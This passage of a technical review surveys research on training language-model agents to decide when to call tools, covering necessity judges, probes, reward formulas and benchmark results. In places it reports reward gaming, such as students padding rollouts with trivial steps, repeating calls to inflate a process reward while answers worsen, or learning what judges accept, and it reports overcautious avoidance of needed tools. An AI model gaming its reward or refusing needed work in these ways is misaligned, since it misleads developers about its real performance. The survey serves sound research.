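*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) reports a similar failure when models estimate how difficult test questions are for people. Larger models weren't reliably more accurate, which the paper attributes to an inability to suppress what they know. Both studies concern human pupils and rely on prompting, so a judge might do better with examples of the student model's mistakes. Developers could even show it the student's answers without the tool, but those answers already measure whether the student needs the tool, so the judge would add little.

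Another approach is to use a strong model's tool choices as a guide. *MENTOR* (Choi, Song et al., 2025) compared a teacher with 235 billion parameters and a student with 8 billion on the same problems. The student called tools more often but solved fewer problems. The teacher concentrated on complex operations, while the student relied on simple or redundant functions and often made calls that failed to run.

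Choi and colleagues then trained smaller students with a reward that includes a bonus for using exactly the same set of tools as the teacher, in any order. A student that omits one of these tools loses the bonus. But the set reflects what the teacher needed. If the teacher multiplies two numbers without a tool and uses only an equation solver, a student that also calls a calculator gets no bonus, even if it can't do the multiplication alone.

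The teacher's choices were still useful. Compared with training on the outcome alone, the full reward raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 2.3 to 3.2 percentage points for four students. Part of that gain may come from a separate reward for calls that run without errors. In a test on one student, adding the tool-matching bonus to the other two rewards raised the mathematics score from 26.7% to 28.0%. Without the bonus, the student also increasingly avoided tools. Choi and colleagues kept only teacher solutions with correct answers, but acknowledge that these may not use tools in the best way. They didn't measure how many of the teacher's calls the students needed.

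### How often models call when they need to

Cheng and colleagues compared when models needed a tool with when they called one, using four models that had not been trained with a necessity judge. The models had a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic questions, which ranged from adding two small numbers to long chains of operations, and a search tool for the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of factual reliability. The table shows the share of all questions on which each model omitted a needed call or made an unnecessary one.

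| Model | Arithmetic: omitted | Arithmetic: unnecessary | TruthfulQA: omitted | TruthfulQA: unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5% | 38.2% | 17.9% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.5% | 12.0% | 18.7% | 23.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.1% | 8.4% | 15.9% | 14.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.0% | 15.0% | 20.1% | 12.7% |

The models' tool use didn't match their needs on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic questions and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual ones. Qwen3-8B mostly erred by calling the calculator when it didn't need to, while Llama-3.2-3B mostly erred by failing to call it when it did. The smallest model's calls were hardly related to its needs. It used the calculator on 25% of the questions where it needed one and 31% of those where it didn't.

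These differences affect how much a judge that scores only executed calls could help. About 92% of Qwen3-8B's arithmetic errors were unnecessary calls, which such a judge can score, but 72% of Llama-3.2-3B's were omitted calls, which leave it nothing to score. Applying the same deduction to both models could improve Qwen3-8B and make Llama-3.2-3B worse.

The rates depend on the strict definition of need, which counts some direct answers as omissions even though many developers would accept the risk of answering without a tool. Some of the omitted searches on TruthfulQA may also not have helped, since Cheng and colleagues didn't require the tool to fix the failure. A looser definition would count some omissions as correct decisions, but also some correct calls as unnecessary.

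### Models that register a need and still don't call

A model may fail to call a tool because nothing in it indicates that the question is too hard, or because such a signal exists but doesn't affect what the model does. Cheng and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take as input the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a question. They trained one probe to predict whether the model needed the tool and another to predict whether it would call the tool.

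Both predictions worked reasonably well, though need was harder to predict on factual questions than on arithmetic. But in the last layers, just before the model starts its reply, the two probes relied on almost unrelated patterns. Cheng and colleagues also traced individual questions through two of the models. In the largest group of errors, the need probe was right and the model did the opposite, and this was common even when the probe was confident. They call this mismatch a knowing-doing gap. They found the same separation between the two patterns in a 70-billion-parameter model.

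They also used the need probe to control the models, forcing a tool call when the probe predicted a need and blocking calls otherwise. On new arithmetic questions, disagreement between need and action fell from 41.6% to 9.4% for Qwen3-8B. On new factual questions, it fell from 28.7% to 15.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. So the probe can improve decisions, at least on questions similar to its training questions.

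It may be too strong to say that the model "knows" its own ability. Long arithmetic expressions are harder than short ones, so a probe could do well by detecting length, even if the model has no estimate of its ability. Cheng and colleagues point out that difficulty is easier to detect from the surface features of arithmetic questions, which may be why the probe did better on them.

Sun and colleagues found the signal in a wider range of tasks. Their benchmark, When2Tool, has 18 environments that test calculation, factual knowledge and following a procedure step by step. Each has easy, medium and hard tasks. An easy task might ask for the capital of France, while a hard one might ask for facts about an invented place that no model could have learned. Given one task that needs a tool and one that doesn't, a probe ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time in six models with 1.7 to 70 billion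 parameters. It still did so 83% to 91% of the time within the medium tasks alone, so it did more than separate obviously easy tasks from impossible ones.

The two studies found different default behavior. Sun and colleagues found mainly overuse of tools, with Llama-3.3-70B, for example, making 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. The two Llama models that Cheng and colleagues tested mostly omitted calls on arithmetic. Differences in the prompts, the tasks and the definition of when a call is needed could all contribute, and neither pattern seems to hold for models in general.

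Sun and colleagues also tried to reduce the number of calls by telling the models that tools were expensive, but this suppressed needed calls along with unnecessary ones. For each call per task that the instruction saved, accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points on easy tasks and 31.5 points on hard ones, averaged over the six models. Starting the model's reply with a short sentence for or against using a tool, depending on the probe, cut calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points.

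Asking the model whether it needs a tool is much less reliable. When Cheng and colleagues had models answer this yes or no before solving each question, the answers were only weakly related to the models' measured needs. Llama-3.1-8B answered no for every question in TruthfulQA, although it needed help with 28% of them by the researchers' standard. A student can therefore contain information about its needs that doesn't appear in the text an external judge reads.

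### What judges pay for in practice

*When Should a VLM Look?* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents CounterCredit, a training method for models that answer questions about images, and audits how well judges' rewards match the needs of a particular student. The student was a 7-billion-parameter model that could crop and enlarge parts of an image. It had been trained on recorded examples but hadn't yet gone through reinforcement learning.

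For each crop, Peng and colleagues measured the probability that the student gave to the correct answer. They counted the crop as needed if this probability was more than 0.05 higher after the crop than if the student had answered immediately. They counted it as used if the probability was also more than 0.05 higher than when random patches of the same image replaced the crop. The second comparison identifies cases where the student gains confidence from making a call, whatever the call returns.

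They then applied several existing rewards to the same calls. One used the relevance judge that Hou and colleagues designed for CodeV, with GPT-4o in that role. Another had the student decide whether each crop was helpful, given only the question and the crop. In each cell below, the first number is the share of rewarded calls that were needed, and the second is the share that were both needed and used. The tests are V* and two versions of HR-Bench, a benchmark of high-resolution images.

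| Calls that receive a reward | V* | HR-Bench-4K | HR-Bench-8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| All calls | 13.9% / 11.8% | 16.1% / 9.8% | 18.1% / 10.4% |
| All calls before a correct answer | 17.4% / 12.8% | 23.2% / 12.4% | 31.1% / 14.6% |
| Calls that GPT-4o approved | 30.2% / 21.0% | 33.1% / 19.3% | 32.6% / 22.4% |
| Calls that the student approved | 22.1% / 14.7% | 24.6% / 20.9% | 29.4% / 22.6% |

On V*, 21.0% of the calls that GPT-4o rewarded were both needed and used, compared with 11.8% of all calls. Using the judge was clearly better than rewarding every call, but most of its rewards still went to calls that the student didn't need or didn't use. GPT-4o also rewarded only about half of the needed calls on V*, since it approved 23.4% of all calls and only 30.2% of those were needed. On the other two tests, it rewarded 59% and 45% of the needed calls.

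The difference in knowledge between judge and student doesn't explain all of this. GPT-4o was asked to judge relevance, not need. A judge asked about need might have done better, or it might have rejected more of the calls that this student needed. The student was also bad at using its tool. It answered 71.7% of the V* questions correctly, while the original model, before any training with crops, got 77.0% right without a tool. Some crops that GPT-4o approved might have helped a student that could use them well.

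The measure of need also has a weakness, because it requires the student to answer at a point where it would otherwise have looked more closely. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't separate the value of the image from the effect of forcing an answer then.

The student wasn't a better judge of its own calls than GPT-4o. GPT-4o's choices contained a higher share of needed calls on all three tests. The share of calls that were both needed and used was 6.3 points higher for GPT-4o on V*, but 1.6 and 0.2 points higher for the student on the HR-Bench tests. This fits the poor results Cheng and colleagues got from yes-or-no questions. Whether a call is needed depends on the student, but the student can't necessarily report it. Developers choosing between the two kinds of judge still have reason to prefer the stronger one.

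### What a student learns from a judge's knowledge

A judge's errors on individual questions matter more if they also affect other questions. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, tested how far the effects of a judge's verdicts spread in a related setting without tools. They trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or reply "I don't know". An answer earned a reward of 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 otherwise, while "I don't know" always earned 0.5.

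Of the 750 training questions, 12 were about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire, and one strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers. After training, one student refused to answer 98% of the new questions of this kind that it had previously answered correctly. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it still gave the right answer to 94% of the questions it had refused.

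The judge's knowledge of individual answers carried over to new questions much less. Students trained with a far stronger judge, or with the correct answers, were hardly better at choosing which new questions to answer than the untrained student was when it simply answered each question 32 times and abstained where its answers disagreed most. Training with this knowledge added about one correct answer per hundred questions. Yue and Vance explain that the student has no judge when it answers a new question, only its own confidence and whatever it has learned about that kind of question.

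If tool training works the same way, a judge that keeps rejecting searches for capitals could teach a student not to search for any capital, including obscure ones it doesn't know. Yue and Vance didn't test tool calls. The outcome reward penalises the wrong answers a student gives when it stops searching, but the worked example shows that this penalty can be too small.

Their results also suggest an alternative to a judge. They rewarded a student for giving the answer that most of its attempts before training agreed on, and for abstaining when those attempts disagreed. On new questions, this worked about as well as training with the correct answers. This disagreement could also indicate when a student needs a tool, although it would miss questions on which the student consistently gives the same wrong answer.

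### Need changes during training

A label that fits the student at the start of training may not fit it later. *Tool-to-Self* (2026), a paper on visual tools, tracks how much a model's accuracy improves when it has tools. The benefit peaked at 6.4 percentage points after 125 training steps and later fell to 3.6, while the model's overall score kept rising. This is probably because the model learned to answer some questions without the tool.

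*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) supports this explanation. It compares students trained with and without an image-cropping tool and tests both without it. Their accuracy developed almost in parallel, so practice on the questions seems to improve a student's unaided ability whether or not it trains with the tool.

This is a problem for methods that measure need only once. *ToolVision* (2026) uses a frozen copy of the student from before reinforcement learning to determine which questions require a tool. Suppose that copy gets a question right half of the time, and the student later gets it right 95% of the time without the tool. The label still marks the tool as needed, so a bonus based on it now encourages an unnecessary call. A strong judge that considered the call unnecessary from the start would now be right. As a student catches up with its judge,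 the judge's view of which calls are necessary becomes more accurate for that student.

How fast a student's need for tools changes probably depends on the task. When Yue and Vance trained with graders that had the answers, the training turned only 1.5 to 2 in 100 answers to new questions from wrong to right, and almost as many from right to wrong. A student's need for factual searches may therefore stay fairly stable, while its need for a calculator or an image tool can shrink as its skills improve.

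Developers can repeat the measurement, but each repeat takes a lot of compute. Ten attempts without tools at each of 1,000 questions add 10,000 rollouts. Kumar, Wu and Suley avoid separate measurements during training by using a value function that keeps learning from the student's latest rollouts.

Action credit may not need frequent updating. In *When Does Action Credit Need Updating?*, Yang and Huang (2026) studied simulated tasks where an agent could take several routes to a goal. Changes to the agent altered the estimated value of each route but rarely changed which of two routes was better. The order meaningfully reversed in none of the comparisons after small updates to the agent and in about 0.1% after moderate ones. The choice between calling a tool and answering directly may be similarly stable from one update to the next, but small changes can add up over hundreds of updates.

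## Making omissions visible: judging steps without a call and listing required calls

Developers can make omitted calls visible without giving up external judges. They can have the student split its whole rollout into steps, so that steps without a call also get a score. Or they can list in advance what each question requires, so that anything the student fails to obtain lowers its reward.

### Scoring the steps without a search

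In *HiPRAG*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train search agents by scoring both the steps that include a search and those that don't. The usual output format makes this hard. In Search-R1, whose set-up they followed, the student can draw a conclusion from the last search, recall a fact from memory and plan the next search in a single block of reasoning. A program can find the searches because they are tagged, but it can't identify where the student relied on memory.

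Wu and colleagues therefore require the student to write its reasoning as a sequence of tagged steps. Each step deals with one sub-question and ends with a conclusion. A search step also contains a query and the text the search engine returned, while a non-search step contains only reasoning before its conclusion. A simple program can then separate the steps. The trained students followed this format in 96.3% of their test rollouts.

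In one example, the user asks who runs the company that makes the graphics chip in the latest PlayStation, and what its shares cost at the last close. The student searches for the latest console, concludes from memory that AMD makes the chip, and then searches for AMD's chief executive and the share price. The conclusion about AMD counts as a step, so a judge can check it even though it would not appear in a list of calls.

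To check a search step, the training program sends the query to the student as a separate question, without any search results. GPT-4.1 mini then compares the student's answer with the step's conclusion. If the two mean the same thing, the step counts as an over-search, because the student evidently didn't need the results. For a non-search step, GPT-5 mini checks whether the statements are true and whether the conclusion follows from the reasoning. If either check fails, the step counts as an under-search, on the assumption that a search would have prevented the error.

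The outcomes of the checks in this table are invented for illustration.

| Conclusion of the step | Type | Check | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latest console is the PlayStation 5 | Search | Without search, the student gives the same answer | Over-search |
| AMD makes the graphics chip | No search | The judge finds this correct | Good |
| Lisa Su runs AMD | Search | Without search, the student gives the same answer | Over-search |
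| The shares closed at $175.40 | Search | Without search, the student doesn't know | Good |

The over-search check measures whether the current student needs a search, so its results change as the student learns. The judge only compares two statements, so its own knowledge hardly matters. But the check samples only one answer from the student, and a lucky guess can make a needed search look unnecessary. It also leaves out the rest of the rollout. If a student looks up the same share price twice, both searches pass because the student can't answer the query from memory either time.

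The under-search check tests only whether the statements a student writes are correct. A true statement passes even if the student guessed it, and an error in logic counts as an under-search even if no search would have fixed it. If the student forgets about the share price altogether, the judge has no false step to find. Wu and colleagues deliberately don't penalise steps that are correct but incomplete. They argue that completeness depends on the student's overall plan, and that penalising such steps tends to make students search too much.

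### A bonus that requires a correct answer

The verdicts enter the reward as a bonus:

$$R = (1-\lambda_f)\,A + \lambda_f\,F + \lambda_p\,A\,F\,\frac{N_{\text{good}}}{N}$$

A is 1 if the final answer is correct and F is 1 if the format is correct; otherwise each is 0. N is the number of steps, and $N_{\text{good}}$ is the number that the judges didn't flag. In the main experiments, $\lambda_f$ is 0.2 and $\lambda_p$ is 0.4, so a correct answer in the right format earns between 1 and 1.4. The PlayStation rollout earns 1.2, because two of its four steps are good.

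If the student had written "Nvidia" in the second step, it would have named the wrong chief executive. The judge would flag the step, but the reward for a wrong final answer is 0.2 regardless of the steps. An under-search flag therefore changes the reward only when the final answer is right despite the false step. When an omission makes the answer wrong, only the outcome reward can correct it, and if every attempt at a question fails, the judge's verdicts on the steps go unused. Wu and colleagues chose this design so that the student first learns to answer correctly and then to search efficiently.

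The bonus is also a single number for the whole rollout, so the training algorithm can't use it to identify which step was bad. A student could raise it by padding the rollout. For example, a rollout with one good step and one unnecessary search gets a bonus of 0.2, and adding two obviously true statements raises it to 0.3.

### Accuracy and both error rates

Wu and colleagues trained students on two question-answering datasets and tested them on seven. An answer counts as correct if it contains the reference answer. The over-search rate is the share of search steps that the judges flagged, and the under-search rate is the share of non-search steps they flagged. Each cell shows the percentage without the bonus, then with it.

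| Student and algorithm | Accuracy | Over-search rate | Under-search rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, PPO | 56.4 → 64.8 | 7.3 → 6.0 | 57.6 → 49.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, PPO | 60.3 → 65.4 | 3.8 → 3.2 | 44.0 → 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, PPO | 59.3 → 64.1 | 6.1 → 4.9 | 47.5 → 38.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, GRPO | 58.5 → 64.4 | 8.4 → 4.1 | 52.1 → 33.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, PPO | 53.3 → 64.5 | 7.6 → 6.2 | 33.9 → 29.0 |
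| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, GRPO | 61.2 → 67.2 | 5.2 → 2.3 | 43.3 → 32.6 |

The bonus improved all three measures for every student, and accuracy rose by 4.8 to 11.2 points. In the same set-up, the over-searching rate was 5.2% without the bonus and 2.3% with it. The paper's abstract reports a much larger drop, from more than 27% to 2.3%, but the 27% comes from systems in earlier work.

The under-search rate is the share of non-search steps that were wrong, not the share of needed searches that the student omitted. A student that takes two of a hundred steps without searching and gets one of them wrong has a rate of 50%. Small numbers of non-search steps would also explain why the rate varies so much between datasets. For the 3B Instruct student trained with PPO, the bonus lowered it from 47.1% to 11.1% on Natural Questions but raised it from 33.2% to 44.4% on TriviaQA. The same judges scored the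 steps in training and in the test, so lower rates may partly mean that the student learned what these judges accept, though the accuracy gains don't depend on the judges.

Wu and colleagues also trained the 3B Instruct student with a bonus based on only one type of step.

| Steps that count towards the bonus | Accuracy | Over-search rate | Under-search rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 6.1% | 47.5% |
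| Search steps only | 58.8% | 4.9% | 52.7% |
| Non-search steps only | 63.3% | 6.6% | 16.9% |
| Both | 64.1% | 4.9% | 38.1% |

Scoring only the searches, as a judge of executed calls does when it looks for unnecessary ones, did not improve accuracy, and the student made more errors in the steps where it didn't search. Scoring only the non-search steps brought 4.0 of the 4.8 points gained with the full bonus, so for this student, the steps that an ordinary judge never scores mattered more. The over-search rates for the search-only variant look wrong. They match those of the full method exactly on all seven datasets, which suggests a copying error, although the accuracy and under-search figures differ as expected.

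### Smaller judges miss more omissions

To check the judges, Wu and colleagues labelled the steps of 200 test rollouts by hand. They also trained the 3B Instruct student again with smaller open models as judges. The first two columns of numbers show how often each pair of judges agreed with the human labels.

| Judges | Agreement on over-search | Agreement on under-search | Student's accuracy | Over-search rate | Under-search rate |
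|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini | 98.3% | 95.6% | 64.1% | 4.9% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3 30B | 97.5% | 94.5% | 64.0% | 4.8% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 96.5% | 92.5% | 63.4% | 4.9% | 42.4% |

With the smallest judges, the over-search rate stayed the same, while the under-search rate rose from 38.1% to 42.4%. This makes sense because even a small model can tell whether two short answers mean the same, which is what the over-search check requires. To detect under-search, the judge has to know the truth well enough to find false statements, and Wu and colleagues suggest that the weaker judges sometimes let invented facts pass.

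A judge's knowledge therefore helps here, although it can be harmful when a judge uses it to decide whether a search was necessary. But the under-search judge has no search engine, so it is probably least reliable on obscure or recent facts, which are the ones a student most needs to search for.

The human check covers only steps the student wrote. It shows that these judges can usually recognise a false statement, which is easier than noticing that a rollout lacks a step. Even errors that are present can be hard to find in long rollouts, as the low detection rate of Wan and colleagues' computer-use judge showed.

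### Rewarding the choice between calling and not calling

*Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents TRUST, a method that scores the decision itself. At each decision point, the student can answer directly, call a tool, ask the user for missing information, or say that it can't help. Each training example specifies the right option, so a direct answer can be identified as an error if the right option was a call.

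The student earns 3 points for the right option, 2 if it confuses a direct answer with a tool call or a question to the user with a refusal, and 1 for any other error. A student that omits a call and answers directly therefore still earns two thirds of the points for the choice, although other parts of the reward depend on the format and on whether the response matches the reference.

Zhou and colleagues multiply the points for the choice by a certainty factor c between 0 and 1. They added it because they had found that ordinary training on decisions makes a student more confident in its wrong choices as well as its right ones. They measure confidence with perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text likely. The factor is

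$$c = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{wrong}} - \mathrm{PPL}_{\text{right}}}{0.1}\right)$$

where PPL is the average perplexity of the wrong or right responses, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If the student finds right and wrong responses equally likely, c is 0.5. If the wrong ones have a perplexity 0.2 higher, c is 0.88.

They tested this on When2Call, a benchmark for these four options. They trained the student, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, on the benchmark's training set. The last column shows the score on ToolSandbox, which tests longer tasks with several tools.

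| Training | When2Call accuracy | Unsupported tool calls | False direct answers | ToolSandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4% | 41.5% | 17.1% | 52.9 |
| Reward without the certainty factor | 72.5% | 5.7% | 24.8% | 39.4 |
| Full TRUST reward | 80.8% | 17.8% | 5.1% | 56.4 |

Without the certainty factor, the student almost stopped making unsupported calls, but it gave more direct answers where it shouldn't have. It also became much worse at longer tasks, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to excessive caution about calling tools. So training with a reward that covers both kinds of error can still reduce one while increasing the other. With the factor, false direct answers fell to 5.1%, but the student made three times as many unsupported calls as without it.

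The factor c helps a lot, but the reason is less certain than the paper suggests. According to the formula, c is the same for all responses to a question, so it can't favour one response over another. It can only change how much the choice counts relative to the format and content of the response. If format and content are equal for all responses, GRPO's normalisation cancels c completely.

For longer conversations, Zhou and colleagues had Qwen3-235B label the right option at up to two important points in each conversation. This lets the training program penalise a missing call mid-conversation without labels for every turn, but it relies on the labelling model to judge whether a call was missing. Another student model trained this way scored 62.3% on When2Call, compared with 43.8% for a method that rewarded only progress through a task checklist.

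### Listing the evidence that a question requires

A list of requirements covers the case that step scoring misses, in which the student never mentions the missing information. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (Long, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses such lists to train an 8-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. The model can crop an image, search for similar images and search for text.

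Each list is called a Necessary Tool-Evidence Path. Each item gives what the student needs to find out, which tool it should use, and what information it should take from the result. For a question about when a game comes out on the Nintendo Switch, the item might be the release date, a text search, and "November 19, 2024".

Long and colleagues build the lists from the student's own attempts before the main training, because a stronger model might skip steps that the student needs. The teacher, Gemini 3.1 Pro, removes redundant steps from successful attempts, keeping those that the answer depends on, and adds missing steps to failed ones. Of the 7,774 lists in their larger training set, 62% came from successful attempts and 38% from failed ones.

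During training, the student never sees the list. For each call, a judge decides whether the student was looking for something on the list that it still needed, and whether its reasoning afterwards contained the required information. The process reward for a list with N items is

$$R_{\text{list}} = \frac{1}{N}\Big(0.7\,H_{\text{info}} + 0.3\,H_{\text{goal}} - 0.3\,M - 0.1\,D\Big)$$

$H_{\text{info}}$ is the number of items for which the student obtained the information, and $H_{\text{goal}}$ is the number of items it tried to find. M is the number of calls that match no item, and D is the number of repeated calls for the same item. The training program halves this reward and adds it to the rewards for the answer and the format.

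The formula divides by N, the length of the list, instead of the number of calls made, so each item the student leaves out lowers its score by 1/N. If a question requires calls A and B and the student makes only call A, it gets 0.5 instead of 1. Averaging judges' scores over the executed calls would give the student full marks for A alone.

The reward doesn't require a correct answer, either. If every attempt at a question fails, an attempt that found one of two items still scores higher than one that found nothing, whereas *HiPRAG*'s bonus would be zero for both.

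The formula can also reward a second try. If a search for a required item returned nothing useful, repeating it subtracts 0.1/N from the reward and adds 0.7/N if it succeeds. Long and colleagues show that repeating the search raises the reward on average if the chance of success exceeds one in seven. Once the student has everything on the list, any further call lowers the reward.

### Fewer wasted calls at similar accuracy

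Long and colleagues compared the full reward with simpler versions on four benchmarks that require searching and three that test visual detail.

| Reward | Search accuracy | Visual accuracy | Overall accuracy | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 58.0% | 85.1% | 69.6% | 3.11 |
| Answer and targeting listed items | 34.6% | 83.4% | 55.5% | 5.36 |
| Answer and full list reward | 59.4% | 83.4% | 69.7% | 1.55 |

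The full list reward halved the number of calls compared with rewarding only the answer, but left overall accuracy almost unchanged. The comparison isn't exact, because the answer-only student trained on a different, smaller set of questions.

In the second version, the student got credit for looking for the right things but not for using what it found, and repeated calls carried no penalty, so it learned to repeat calls. On the Nintendo Switch question, it made eight more searches after the first one had returned the release date. During training, its process reward rose while its answers got worse.

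These results show that the list reduces waste, but they provide little evidence about omissions. Long and colleagues had a judge examine 300 rollouts per model and found that 78.8% of their student's calls were necessary and used, compared with 69.0% for SenseNova-MARS, the strongest earlier model in their comparison. They didn't report how often the students failed to look for evidence they needed. A human check of 100 judged cases found 97% agreement, but those cases covered whether answers were correct and whether the calls the student made were useful. Neither they nor Wu and colleagues removed a necessary step from a good rollout to test whether the judge would detect the omission.

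### Lists of reference calls

The required items can also be exact tool calls, which a program can check without a judge. *Synthesize and Reward* does this with a coverage score:

$$R_{\text{coverage}} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} m(g)\,o(g)$$

G is the set of required steps. For each step g, m(g) is 1 if the student made a matching call, and o(g) is 1 if all the steps that g depends on came before it. A student that leaves out one call can therefore lose credit for more than one step. If a payment requires an account number from an earlier lookup and the student skips the lookup and guesses the number, the student gets no coverage credit for the lookup or the payment.

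A coverage score alone rewards extra calls, because each one is another chance to match something on the list. *Synthesize and Reward* therefore adds a penalty once the number of calls exceeds a budget of about one and a half times the number in the reference, so a task with four reference calls has a budget of six. This leeway seems important. On the multi-turn part of BFCL, a benchmark for tool calls, a 4-billion-parameter student scored 29.0% with the leeway, 25.0% with no penalty, and 22.4% when the penalty applied to every call beyond the reference number.

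The training set also includes 1,122 examples, about 8% of the total, in which the right decision is to make no call. On these, the student receives a reward of 1 if it makes no call and 0 otherwise. The examples come from datasets of requests that don't need any of the available tools. They don't cover questions that a tool could answer but that this student can already answer without one.

*MATCH* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) also averages over the reference calls. A call scores 0.4 for the right tool, another 0.3 if its argument names are right, and another 0.3 if their values are right too. Extra calls are not penalized. If the student should have made a call but its output contains no block of tool calls, it receives a fixed penalty, whose size the paper doesn't give.

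This penalty makes a complete omission score lower than a call to the wrong tool, which earns zero. But Liu and colleagues left examples that require a direct answer out of the reinforcement learning, so this stage never rewarded the student for correctly making no call. Even so, on BFCL questions for which no tool was suitable, the student correctly made no call 80.4% of the time, up from 62.7% before training. Liu and colleagues didn't test the fixed penalty separately, so its contribution is unknown.

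Applying the published formulas to the earlier example with two required calls shows how differently these rewards treat an omission. The figures exclude any reward for the answer or the format, and assume that calls A and B don't depend on each other, every call works, and the student uses the results.

| Calls made | Long and colleagues | *Synthesize and Reward* | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
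| A and B | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| A only | 0.50 | 1.05 | 0.50 |
| None | 0 | 0 | Fixed penalty |
| A, B and unnecessary C | 0.85 | 1.23 | 1.00 |

Omitting B lowers the reward in all three schemes, by half in two of them but only by about a fifth in *Synthesize and Reward*, which gives most of its points for the quality of the calls the student did make. If the answer adds 1 point, as in the earlier example, Long and colleagues' scheme gives 1.5 to the careful rollout with a correct answer and 1.0 to a lucky guess.

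### Rewarding recall alone teaches the student to call everything

Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy Is Enough*, tested what happens when the reward covers only omissions. They trained Qwen2.5 7B to answer chemistry questions that require two to six tool calls, or 3.15 on average. One version of the reward was recall, the share of reference calls that the student made with the right arguments. Another was the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of the student's calls that were in the reference:

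$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The results below measure recall and precision by the names of the tools.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Calls per question | Attempts that ended without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.3% | 19.7% | 18.33 | 97% |
| F1 | 90.0% | 94.3% | 3.06 | 0% |

With the recall reward, the student called almost every required tool, but it kept calling tools until it ran out of attempts. About half of its calls repeated a tool it had already used. If a question requires three calls and the student makes 18, including those three, its recall is 1.0 but its F1 score is only 0.29. The F1 reward falls with every unnecessary call, which gives the student an incentive to stop.

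But with the F1 reward, the student also failed to call 10% of the required tools, up from under 2%. That is a good trade here, since a student that never answers is useless, but it shows why no single setting eliminates both errors.

Dariani and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with imitation, in which the student learns to reproduce the reference calls directly. Each cell shows recall of required tools.

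| Student | Before training | Reinforcement learning with F1 | Imitation | Imitation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.2% | 90.0% | 93.2% | 95.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.9% | 93.6% | 94.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 73.8% | 77.3% | 93.5% | 95.1% |

The smallest student still missed 23% of the required tools after reinforcement learning, even though the reward penalised every omission. After imitation it missed fewer than 7%. Dariani and colleagues explain that imitation shows the student each call word by word, while reinforcement learning summarises a whole attempt in one number. Another likely reason is that a reward can only reinforce calls the student makes. A list of required calls lets the training program detect an omission, but it doesn't show the student the missing call.

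### When several sequences of calls are valid

A question often has more than one good solution. Suppose the reference for the earlier Fahrenheit question about Paris and Oslo contains two weather lookups in Celsius. A student that requests both temperatures in Fahrenheit gets the answer more directly, but its arguments differ from those in the reference.

This student would receive very different rewards under the four schemes. The F1 reward of Dariani and colleagues requires matching arguments, so neither call counts. Liu and colleagues give each call 0.7, because only the values are wrong. *Synthesize and Reward* gives full credit for coverage, which requires the right argument names but not the right values, and deducts a little elsewhere. In the scheme of Long and colleagues, a sensible judge would give full credit, since the student looked for and found both temperatures.

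Describing the required information is therefore more flexible than listing exact calls. It only partly solves the problem, because each item in Long and colleagues' lists also names an expected tool. If the student finds the same information with another tool, the judge may reject a good call. A program could also store several valid solutions and compare the student's calls with the closest one, but somebody would have to find them all.

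Exact matching can also make a reward noisy. Dariani and colleagues tried a reward for repeating the reference values in the final answer. Only 57% of the numbers matched exactly, although 92% were within 1% of the right value, and this version of the training was the least stable. References can also go out of date. The researchers removed 57 of their 1,623 training questions because live tools no longer returned the recorded results.

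### Whose view of need the list contains

A list records what its author considered necessary. Building it from the student's attempts brings it closer to the student's needs, but the teacher still decides which steps to keep and supplies the missing steps in failed attempts. In the hardest visual dataset that Long and colleagues used, 82% of the lists came from failed attempts. The lists therefore depend most on the teacher for the questions the student finds hardest. Long and colleagues acknowledge that the teacher limits the quality of the lists and that completing failed attempts is harder than pruning successful ones.

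The results may depend on which model writes the reference calls. *Synthesize and Reward* regenerated its training data with a different teacher, and a 4-billion-parameter student then scored 22.6% instead of 29.0% on the multi-turn part of BFCL. That drop is about as large as the biggest effect of any change to the reward. An 8-billion-parameter student scored almost the same with both teachers, and scores on the other two benchmarks changed little. The new teacher also wrote new questions, so the drop may not come from the reference calls.

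A list can also require calls that the student doesn't need. Of the 4,855 questions that Long and colleagues used to train their final model, only five had a list without tool calls. On the others, a student that already knows the answer gets none of the list reward if it answers directly. The lists also stay fixed during training, so they don't reflect what the student learns. *HiPRAG* handles unneeded calls better because it checks each search against the current student.

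## Comparing the student with and without the tool

When developers know the correct answers to the training questions, they can check whether a call was necessary without asking a judge. They have the student answer with and without the call and base the reward on the difference. This shows whether the student being trained needs the call, and it also reveals calls that make an answer worse. But these methods mostly examine calls the student made, so, like judges, they have difficulty with omitted ones.

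### The answer before and after the call

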